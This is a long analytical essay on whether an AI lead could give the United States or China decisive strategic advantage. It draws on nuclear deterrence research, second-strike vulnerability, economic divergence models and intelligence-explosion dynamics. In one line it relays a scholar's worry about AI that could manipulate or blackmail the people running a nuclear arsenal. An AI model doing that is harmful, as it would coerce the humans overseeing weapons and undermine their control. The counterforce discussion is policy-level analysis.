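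Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear states. Some crises involved more than two such states, and he counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (Kroenig, 2013) reports that states with more warheads achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for states with fewer. Kroenig writes that he had expected to find no effect.

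Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue. They studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A state makes a compellent threat to force its target to change something, and a deterrent threat to keep its target from doing so. They report that nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states more than 30 percent. They still found no nuclear advantage after statistically controlling for other differences.

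They also looked again at Kroenig's 20 crises. By the original coding, the side with more warheads won ten of them, which they call a coin flip. That comparison is unfair to Kroenig because eight of the other ten crises have no winner in their own table. The side with fewer warheads was the sole winner only twice, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and in Angola in 1975. Their stronger objection is that several of the victories were successes for deterrence. For instance, Kroenig credits the United States with winning the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, though all it achieved was that China did not attack.

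Kroenig replies that the line between deterrence and compellence is often blurred. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States was compelling if the status quo included the Soviet missiles in Cuba and deterring if it didn't. He is also suspicious of Sechser and Fuhrmann's data because some of their tests seem to show that military weakness helps a state coerce others. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, still insist on the distinction and accuse advocates of superiority of trying to extract concessions with weapons meant to prevent catastrophe. The distinction is essential to the argument for parity because being able to deter a rival does not give a country the power to coerce it.

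Kroenig's result was statistically fragile. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed his data and noted that the 52 observations are really 26 pairs, because one side's victory usually settles the other side's result. The data file had wrongly sorted them into 17 groups. Correcting this raised the p-value, the probability of a result this strong if superiority made no difference, from 0.003 to 0.039. A further correction for the small sample raised it to 0.072, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They found that winning was more consistently linked with an assured second-strike capability than with nuclear superiority, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

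The choice of cases is also open to question. Glaser would drop five American-Soviet crises in which hardly anyone imagined a nuclear war, including Angola and a 1984 dispute over fighter jets for Nicaragua. The serious crises, over Berlin and Cuba, mostly came before mutual assured destruction was firmly in place. That leaves almost no evidence about superiority between two superpowers with secure forces. Even a correctly coded victory can mislead about the value of superiority. The original coding counts the 1999 Kargil conflict as a win for India, which probably had material for more warheads than Pakistan. But Pegahi notes that Pakistan started the fighting anyway, and that India kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir.

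Better coding of past crises may never settle how much a nuclear advantage matters. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that states which expect to lose a confrontation tend to avoid it. The states that do enter crises are therefore well matched in power and commitment, and who wins depends on what happens during the crisis. An advantage could help a great deal and still barely show in the outcomes of crises, because weaker states would have conceded before any crisis began. Nuclear capabilities should matter more when a threat surprises its target, as the American threat to Japan did in 1945.

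The evidence doesn't justify confidence that nuclear superiority is worthless, but it gives even less support to spending heavily on it against a rival that can still retaliate. Kroenig and Glaser agree that superiority helps against a country that can't inflict overwhelming damage, such as North Korea. Their dispute would apply to an AI lead that left the rival able to retaliate, but by either man's account, a lead that removed that ability would give its holder leverage.

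### The ABM Treaty

A country can also escape vulnerability by building a shield to shoot down the other side's missiles. Such a shield works best against a rival that has already lost most of its weapons, which makes it more threatening than it looks. In the earlier case of 100 single-warhead missiles on each side, suppose one country also has 100 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If the rival strikes first with all its missiles, each warhead meets one interceptor and about 50 get through. If the country with the shield strikes first, the rival has only 20 warheads left to fire back. The country can then fire five interceptors at each warhead, which leaves each a 1 in 32 chance of getting through, and on average fewer than one does. The rival therefore has good reason to build more missiles, and in a crisis it may feel that it must fire them before it loses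 them.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site. This offered almost no defence against an arsenal of thousands of warheads. Each government agreed to leave its own population exposed so that the other would be sure it could retaliate. Tannenwald calls the ABM Treaty the one that most enshrined the idea of the nuclear revolution, because it codified mutual vulnerability.

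Both countries gave up less than it sounds, since the interceptors of the time could not have stopped a large attack. The treaty also left them other ways to seek an advantage. Both deployed missiles with many warheads, the change that undid stability in the example above, and the United States kept looking for Soviet submarines. President Reagan tried to escape vulnerability through missile defence in the 1980s, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Even so, two hostile governments accepted legal limits on protecting their own people for 30 years, which is probably the best precedent for deliberately accepting parity.

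### What an AI balance would need

For an AI balance to work in the same way, each country would need a means of retaliating that its rival's AI could not find, disable or block. Wohlstetter's hurdles are a useful test because a weapon can fail at any of them. A cyberattack that stopped the order to retaliate would prevent retaliation just as destroying the missiles would. Nuclear arsenals might continue to meet this condition, as James Fearon expects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

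Extra capability would also have to lose its value at some point, as extra warheads do. AI may be less like the missile in this respect than like the *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. An AI system that searches for software flaws competes directly with the system that defends the software, so a better one can make a worse one useless. If a country's safety depends on its AI holding off the other country's AI, a fairly small lead could be dangerous, and the two would need to stay roughly equal to be safe, which nuclear rivals never had to do. A country protected by weapons that AI can't reach could fall far behind and still be secure.

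Both governments would also have to believe in the balance. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it wrongly feared losing its deterrent, or provoke a crisis it couldn't survive because it wrongly felt safe. Nuclear rivals could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which gave them some basis for their beliefs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, and notes that their critics point to differences including that AI is hard to detect and that its development is fast and uncertain.

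Speed matters because a country must keep fixing weaknesses in its second-strike capability. During the Cold War, a country that learned its submarines were too noisy usually had years to build quieter ones. With AI, it could have much less time to notice a new threat to its ability to retaliate and fix the weakness before its rival exploited it.

To accept rough AI parity, the United States and China would each have to give up some ways of making themselves safer, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the ABM Treaty. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after they had become mutually vulnerable. The Soviet Union had earlier rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If AI follows that pattern, the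 United States and China would both have to be vulnerable, and know it, before either would sign a treaty.

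## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent dominance

Nuclear arsenals can protect a country that falls behind in AI only if AI can't defeat them. If it can, the leader might be able to dominate everyone else. Most of the dispute about decisive strategic advantage is about whether AI can defeat nuclear arsenals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz quotes his definition, a level of advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Pimpale uses a purely military definition, under which a state has this advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest use a stricter test from forthcoming work by Coates,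 which requires that the state be able to secure the outcomes it wants across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely.

On the strict definition, a decisive strategic advantage combines a large lead, the ability to coerce rivals, and permanence. A country can have some of these without the others. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, as the political scientist James Fearon notes in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. The United States has an enormous lead over North Korea but very little ability to coerce it. A country could also gain the power to coerce and then lose it. Patell and Guest write that China might expect an American decisive advantage to be only temporary, which contradicts the definition they adopt. They mean a temporary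 ability to coerce, which would still be frightening.

### What it would take to escape retaliation

The military route to dominance requires a leader to defeat its rival's second-strike capability. In practice, it would have to do most of the following at nearly the same time:

- find and destroy the rival's missile submarines,
- find and destroy its mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles,
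- destroy the missiles in fixed silos before the rival can fire them,
- disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate,
- shoot down any missiles that survive, and
- be confident enough in all of this to bet the country on it.

Some of these methods can substitute for others. A leader with a perfect missile defence would not need to find the submarines, and if the rival could never send a launch order, the leader would not need to disarm it straight away. But nobody expects any of these methods to be perfect, so a leader would have to combine several.

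Aschenbrenner thinks that sole possession of very advanced AI could make permanent dominance possible, and he wants the United States to get there first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the same claim but proposes that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an approach known as MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction). In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike was always physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could make it cheap.

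Fearon disagrees, and so do Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. Winter-Levy and Lalwani made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and at greater length on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. All three accept that AI will help an attacker with each task, but they doubt it will help enough, because the defender can respond, often cheaply, and the attacker can't rehearse.

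### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Submarines are also getting quieter, and the oceans are getting noisier. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that mean little separately, such as sonar readings, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that satellites can sometimes detect. Pimpale imagines a dense constellation of radar satellites searching for wakes. Other satellites would use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, to find even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, since the satellites could detect them only briefly.

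The defender has several answers. It can jam the sensors, use decoys that play recordings of a submarine, and guard the waters near its own coast. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the nuclear powers could move their submarines into lakes, including Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. (China might want to think twice, because Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, well within the range of Pimpale's lidar.)

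Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. How reassuring this is depends on the pace of research. OpenAI has published a paper on what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century. Before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, detection science would already be 50 years beyond what the country had expected by the end of their service. At that speed, 20 years of ordinary progress would take two years. The same research could also make submarines quieter, but a country with much weaker AI would get less of that benefit, and it couldn't rebuild a fleet in two years.

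Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures that could be used to train an AI system to recognize them. An approximate location would be enough, because in most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, and a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

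But a country can protect its launchers without advanced AI. Lalwani lists netting over roads, dummy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites themselves. This is a strong point against the idea that the country with better AI must win, because its rival can hide launchers without understanding that AI.

An American lead in AI would probably threaten China's retaliatory nuclear forces sooner than an equal Chinese lead would threaten America's. American submarines can hide in the Atlantic or the Pacific, whereas China relies more on mobile launchers and keeps its submarines closer to home.

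### Missile defence and the cost of winning

A missile defence against Russia or China would have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell real warheads from decoys, and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

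The usual objection to missile defence is its cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel out the other side's spending. In Pimpale's example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, so the defence loses. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defence would win.

Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware perhaps ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring an interceptor down to the price of a missile, and the rival could still add decoys. Even a tenfold cut looks optimistic. Research and overheads make up between half and 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, so if AI did all of that work for free, a rocket would still cost a third to a half as much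 as it does now. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks some parts could become far cheaper, and gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to orient themselves. They can cost over $100,000, although their components may cost only a few thousand.

Fearon adds that a country could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. It might hide small bombs in its enemy's territory, as smugglers hide drugs, or release underwater drones near a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. These weapons would get around even a perfect missile defence, but they would make the world more dangerous. A government that had hidden bombs in foreign cities would have to trust the people guarding them, and a war could start if one were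 discovered.

### Command systems

The leading country might prefer to block its rival's order to retaliate. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command centres. AI is already good at finding software flaws, and American models are much better at it than Chinese ones. Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help disable such a system, though he stresses that its chances of success are very uncertain.

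Nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their command systems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed. Fearon expects countries to respond to better AI by isolating their nuclear systems from outside networks much more strictly. He also points out that an attack on a command system would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

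A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for buying time. If it delayed retaliation by a few hours, the attacker could use that time to hunt for mobile launchers. A cyberattack would thus be more dangerous combined with Pimpale's satellites than alone.

### How sure a leader would have to be

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a submarine carrying that many escaped, a missile defence that stopped 99 percent of the warheads would still let two through on average.

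The attempts wouldn't really be independent. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design, so the attacker would be more likely to destroy all ten and also more likely to miss several. It couldn't find out in advance which would happen, because nobody can practise destroying China's nuclear forces. Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from its failures.

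The best argument against a disarming strike seems to me to be that a leader would have to trust a plan no one had ever tried. That would be true even if AI improved so suddenly that the defender had no time to deploy netting, decoys and new submarines, which could happen. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and then stake American cities on it. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom both Fearon and Winter-Levy cite, argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

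A government might accept less than certainty, though. One school of nuclear strategy, which has long influenced American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage is worth having. By that standard, the leading country could benefit from AI that destroyed 90 percent of its rival's weapons. Engineering can't determine what level of damage is unacceptable, because that depends on the country's leaders and on what is at stake.

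Moral restraint may also weaken. Large warheads would kill tens of millions of people through fallout, even in a perfect strike. Pimpale, drawing on work by Lieber and Press, argues that more accurate missiles would allow much smaller warheads and reduce deaths to tens of thousands. Winter-Levy points out that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't accept it. That precedent is only mildly comforting, because the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Europe, and a country with a decisive lead might behave differently if it faced no serious retaliation of any kind.

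Coates concludes, according to Patell and Guest, that technical obstacles make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely even for a country that has powerful AI to itself. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion but makes an exception for AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal. He has no answer to that, and he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. I think they are right about any lead close to today's, which is some months long. They are less convincing about a lead of decades of research, because they list only countermeasures that people can imagine now.

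In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired Air Force general Shanahan warns that AI that reliably located missile submarines could make a country less confident that it could retaliate. That country may then put its forces on hair-trigger alert or let junior officers launch them.

### The economic route

A country might also come to dominate by growing far richer than its rivals. Leads normally fade. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND article, notes that Britain once had a monopoly on advanced machinery and the United States dominated semiconductors, and that both leads eroded as other countries imitated them. The full report of the same name (Sytsma, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what would have to be true for AI to break this pattern. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that, without a large outside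 shock, nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter.

The model has two economies in which AI can replace any human worker. It tracks the gap between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware (the chips, data centres and electricity they have to run it). Three feedback loops can widen the gaps:

- Better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, which is the intelligence explosion.
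- Using AI widely generates experience that improves it, and better AI gets used more widely.
- AI raises income, income pays for hardware, and hardware allows more AI.

Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow a lead. Suppose that on their own they would shrink both the technology gap and the deployment gap by 20 percent a year, but that each gap also adds a fraction *b* of its own size to the other every year. If the two gaps start equal, both change by *b* − 0.2 of their size a year. With *b* at 0.1 they shrink by 10 percent a year, and with *b* at 0.3 they grow by 10 percent a year. As long as hardware isn't scarce and better AI doesn't directly speed up research, the lead grows when the product of the two feedbacks is greater than the product of the two rates of decay, which here means *b*² > 0.04.

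The model therefore has two regimes, one in which the countries converge and one in which the gap between them keeps growing. The size of the initial lead doesn't determine which regime applies, but a longer head start makes the gap larger sooner if the leader is already pulling away.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. The economies converged in only 20 to 24 percent of the simulations. The leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could respond. In the rest, the leader was pulling away but was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

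Most of this result comes from the range chosen for one number, and the percentages aren't probabilities. That number describes how AI research feeds on itself, and it could fall anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5. Any positive value makes the economies diverge, and about five-eighths of the range is positive, so most simulations were bound to diverge whatever the other inputs were. If the draws were spread evenly, about 2,500 simulations had a positive value, and in 1,942 of them (78 percent) the leader became 100 times richer. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5 percent) reached that point and more than half converged.

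In this model, an overwhelming economic lead depends almost entirely on an intelligence explosion whose benefits mostly stay with the leader. Using AI to speed up research isn't enough if the follower can soon copy the results. For the top of the range, Sytsma assumes, as a simplification, that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software research would remain out of the follower's reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, a quarter is too high. The calculation also turns a fixed difference in growth rates into a rate that compounds on the gap itself, which exaggerates the divergence once the gap is large. And if catching up becomes easier the further behind a country is, as Sytsma acknowledges it might, the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

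### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested two policies that the follower could adopt once the leader is five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and expansion. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each policy prevented a gap that would otherwise have reached 100-fold.

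| Why the leader is pulling away | Follower's policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Deployment and reinvestment | Full-stack denial | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Deployment and reinvestment | Ecosystem containment | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

During an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevents the 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower starts early, compared with 11.5 percent if it waits for a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that a follower gains most by acting while the gap is small, and that timing matters more than the strength of denial. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful because moving from weak to strong denial at the fivefold mark raises the success rate about fourfold in an intelligence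 explosion and threefold without one.

It's also unclear how China could use full-stack denial, the policy that works best. The United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips because it and its allies control most of the supply, but China has no comparable control over American computing power. Full-stack denial closely resembles what the United States already does to China, and if the leader used it, the same controls would help keep the follower behind. A follower that wanted to act early might therefore turn to spying or sabotage, neither of which the model includes.

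### From wealth to coercion

Sytsma cautions that a decisive economic advantage doesn't necessarily bring the power to coerce, and isn't necessarily permanent. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, ten times Sytsma's threshold for an extreme gap, yet they still can't make it do things it strongly opposes. He adds that states have had very mixed results using sanctions, cyberattacks or propaganda to coerce nuclear powers.

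However, the argument that escaping retaliation costs too much is weaker if the leader is very rich. Suppose the leader is 100 times richer than the follower, and the follower spends 1 percent of its income on missiles. If stopping the missiles costs ten times as much as building them, the leader has to spend 10 percent of the follower's income, which is only 0.1 percent of its own. The cost-exchange ratio still favours the follower, but the leader can easily afford the expense. A leader that rich could therefore pay for the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes, even if AI never made them cheap.

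Greater wealth would not let the leader test the system or find a bomb hidden in a warehouse, so the economic route is best seen as a slower way to reach the same military obstacle. In Sytsma's simulations, a leader with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, which would give the follower more time to prepare than a sudden breakthrough in weapons would.

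### Whether lock-in would require force

A country whose lead in AI let it disarm its rival would still have to keep that ability. For as long as it wanted to stay dominant, it would have to stop the rival from building new weapons, hiding old ones, stealing its AI and catching up in research. Its own government would also have to keep wanting dominance after every change of leadership.

A state with a decisive lead in AI could attack its rival and then occupy or watch the defeated country. It could instead threaten to attack unless the rival gave up its weapons and accepted inspections, or it could do neither and rely on staying ahead of everything the rival tried. Pimpale thinks a state that could win almost any war would have enormous bargaining power without fighting one. That is plausible, but the threat works only if the rival believes the leader would carry it out, and waiting gives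 the rival more time to hide its weapons.

A country might be able to lock in an economic lead without attacking anyone, if its economy keeps growing faster because it is already larger and more advanced. I doubt that this would lock in military dominance over a nuclear power, because the rival would keep its arsenal and keep looking for ways to protect it. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly partly because it was unwilling to use force to preserve it.

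AI could let a dominant state control a rival less brutally than in the past. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements, and a dominant state could use the same tools to watch a disarmed rival without occupying it. But it would still have to get the rival to disarm. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to become permanent should therefore say whether the United States would attack China, or credibly threaten to, to make that happen. Most advocates of racing say little about this. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both hope that China would accept a deal, but neither explains what would happen if it refused and kept its missiles.

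### What this means for accepting parity

If AI can't defeat nuclear retaliation, a lead is still worth having, but it's worth less than supporters of racing suppose. Mateusz describes a United States that has more bargaining power and would probably win a war against China, though with sizable losses. Fearon thinks better AI could help a country take or hold territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, and help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But no lead would let the United States dictate terms to Beijing when the Chinese government's survival was at stake. By accepting rough parity, Washington would give up some advantages, but not a decisive victory, which a lead couldn't have delivered. For the same reason, it would have less to fear from a Chinese lead, which weakens one of the main reasons for racing.

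In that case, the two countries' AI could differ a good deal without ending rough parity, but both would need to protect their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy warns that this could be expensive and dangerous, because mobile launchers have more accidents when driven faster, and commanders who can fire without orders might do so by mistake. An American promise not to seek a disarming capability could spare both sides some of the expense and danger, if China believed it.

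If permanent dominance is possible, parity is worth much more, because it protects each country from domination by the other. Parity is also much harder to keep, because a government that thinks it might win permanent control has a strong reason to abandon it, and a rival that fears losing has a strong reason to stop that government. The countries would also have to keep their AI much closer together than present measurements allow, since a gap that looks harmless in test scores might be enough for one country to find the other's submarine fleet.

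A treaty could help, but Pimpale points out that the leader has no incentive to sign one that benefits only the follower. Arms control has worked when both sides had something to give up, which suggests that the two countries should agree on limits before either knows it will win. The United States already has better models and several times as much computing power, so it may believe it will win. But it can't tell from a lead of some months whether it would keep the benefits of an intelligence explosion to itself, whether the resulting weapons would work, or whether a president would ever trust them enough to use them.

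## Whether parity can survive a sudden jump in capability

A lead of a few months matters little if AI improves slowly, but it could be decisive if the leader gained years of progress in that time. People who expect such a jump usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, driven by AI that does AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same.

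### How AI could speed up its own progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into two steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable for the same amount of training compute, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Algorithmic improvements have already cut the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to about a 700th of what it was.

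Good's intelligence explosion isn't guaranteed, because new ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. With the number of people and chips held fixed, progress speeds up by itself only if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent. For example, if the improvement would raise that rate by only 0.4 percent without help from AI, more capable AI has to add more than 0.6 percent. If the total is exactly 1 percent, progress is exponential, and if it is less, progress slows down.

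Several bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI can write code but can't judge which experiments are worth running, human researchers become the slowest part. Testing ideas also requires chips, so a thousand brilliant AI researchers with enough chips for ten would spend most of their time waiting. Running the AI researchers and training each new model take more chips still. Good training data may also run out.

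*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought, sorts explosions by what AI improves. In a software explosion, AI improves only the software that runs on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion, it also helps produce more of them. A software explosion is the most dangerous for parity because it could happen inside one company within months, without any new construction that satellites could detect. It would also favour the United States, which has most of the chips. Chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide, and China's manufacturing strength would help it keep up in a race to build them.

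### Two growth laws

Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. If capability grows exponentially, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. If it doubles every year, for example, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date when the curve becomes vertical. This is hyperbolic growth, in which a doubling of capability quadruples the speed of progress. The follower is three months behind the leader, so its capability is 1/(T − t + 3), with time in months. The leader is therefore 1 + 3/(T − t) times as capable. The table also gives the ratio for a seven-month lag, which is within the range of current estimates for China.

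| Time left before T | Ratio with a three-month lag | Ratio with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Three months | 2 | 3.3 |
| One month | 4 | 8 |
| One week | about 14 | about 31 |

The follower never falls more than three months behind the leader, but by a week before T, the leader has gained so much in the previous three months that the two are no longer close in capability.

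The real world won't follow this curve all the way. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) mentions that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that T would be Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed decades before that date.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason to expect AI to stop following the curve too. AI improves in rounds, as each system helps to build the next, and each round takes time. Ord uses a toy model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI does the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no round can be shorter than a week, only a finite number fit before any date, and the curve never becomes vertical, however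 much each round adds. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short.

Parity could still break even if the capability curve never becomes vertical at some date T. Ord imagines such a case, in which capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued for a year, capability would grow about 300-fold. By the end of the third month, the leader would be 1.7 times as capable as a follower three months behind, and by the end of the twelfth it would be 9 times as capable.

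Ord finds it plausible that growth would settle into a new exponential at machine speed, then flatten as it approached a limit. If the doubling time fell from a year to a month and stayed there, the ratio between the leader and a follower three months behind would rise from 1.19 to 8, then hold steady. Once the leader reached the limit, the follower would catch up about three months later, provided both countries faced the same limit. If the limit depended on how many chips a country had, the leader could stay ahead.

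The assumption that both countries are on the same path understates how far the follower could fall behind. Ord discusses a standard formula in which the speed of progress depends on the amount of AI labour, which is a country's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its AI. Suppose the United States and China started with identical software, the United States had seven times the compute, and it took four times the labour to double the pace of research. American progress would then be 2.6 times as fast (the square root of seven) at every level of capability. If the United States reached T in 12 months, China would need almost 32, a lag of 20 months even though they started level.

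It is also hard to say what a ratio of 14 would mean in practice. Ord notes that progress in computer chess looks linear when measured by ratings and exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. AI that was 14 times as efficient could do the same work with a fourteenth of the chips, but the added efficiency might not help it find a submarine. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar doubt by distinguishing narrow skill at improving AI from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the world.

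### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the company for 11 weeks with access to internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

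Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The lower figure matters for parity because a speed-up confined to Anthropic would pull it ahead of both American and Chinese rivals. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

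Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Fast progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. On these estimates, a shortage of chips holds research back strongly, since a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace.

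Deciding which experiments to run may be one of the hardest parts of research to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research tasks. A model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

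Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. If this carried over to real laboratories, a company using a model seven months behind the best would get only about a fifth as much from the same experiments (2^(7/3) is about 5). China's chip shortage would add to that disadvantage.

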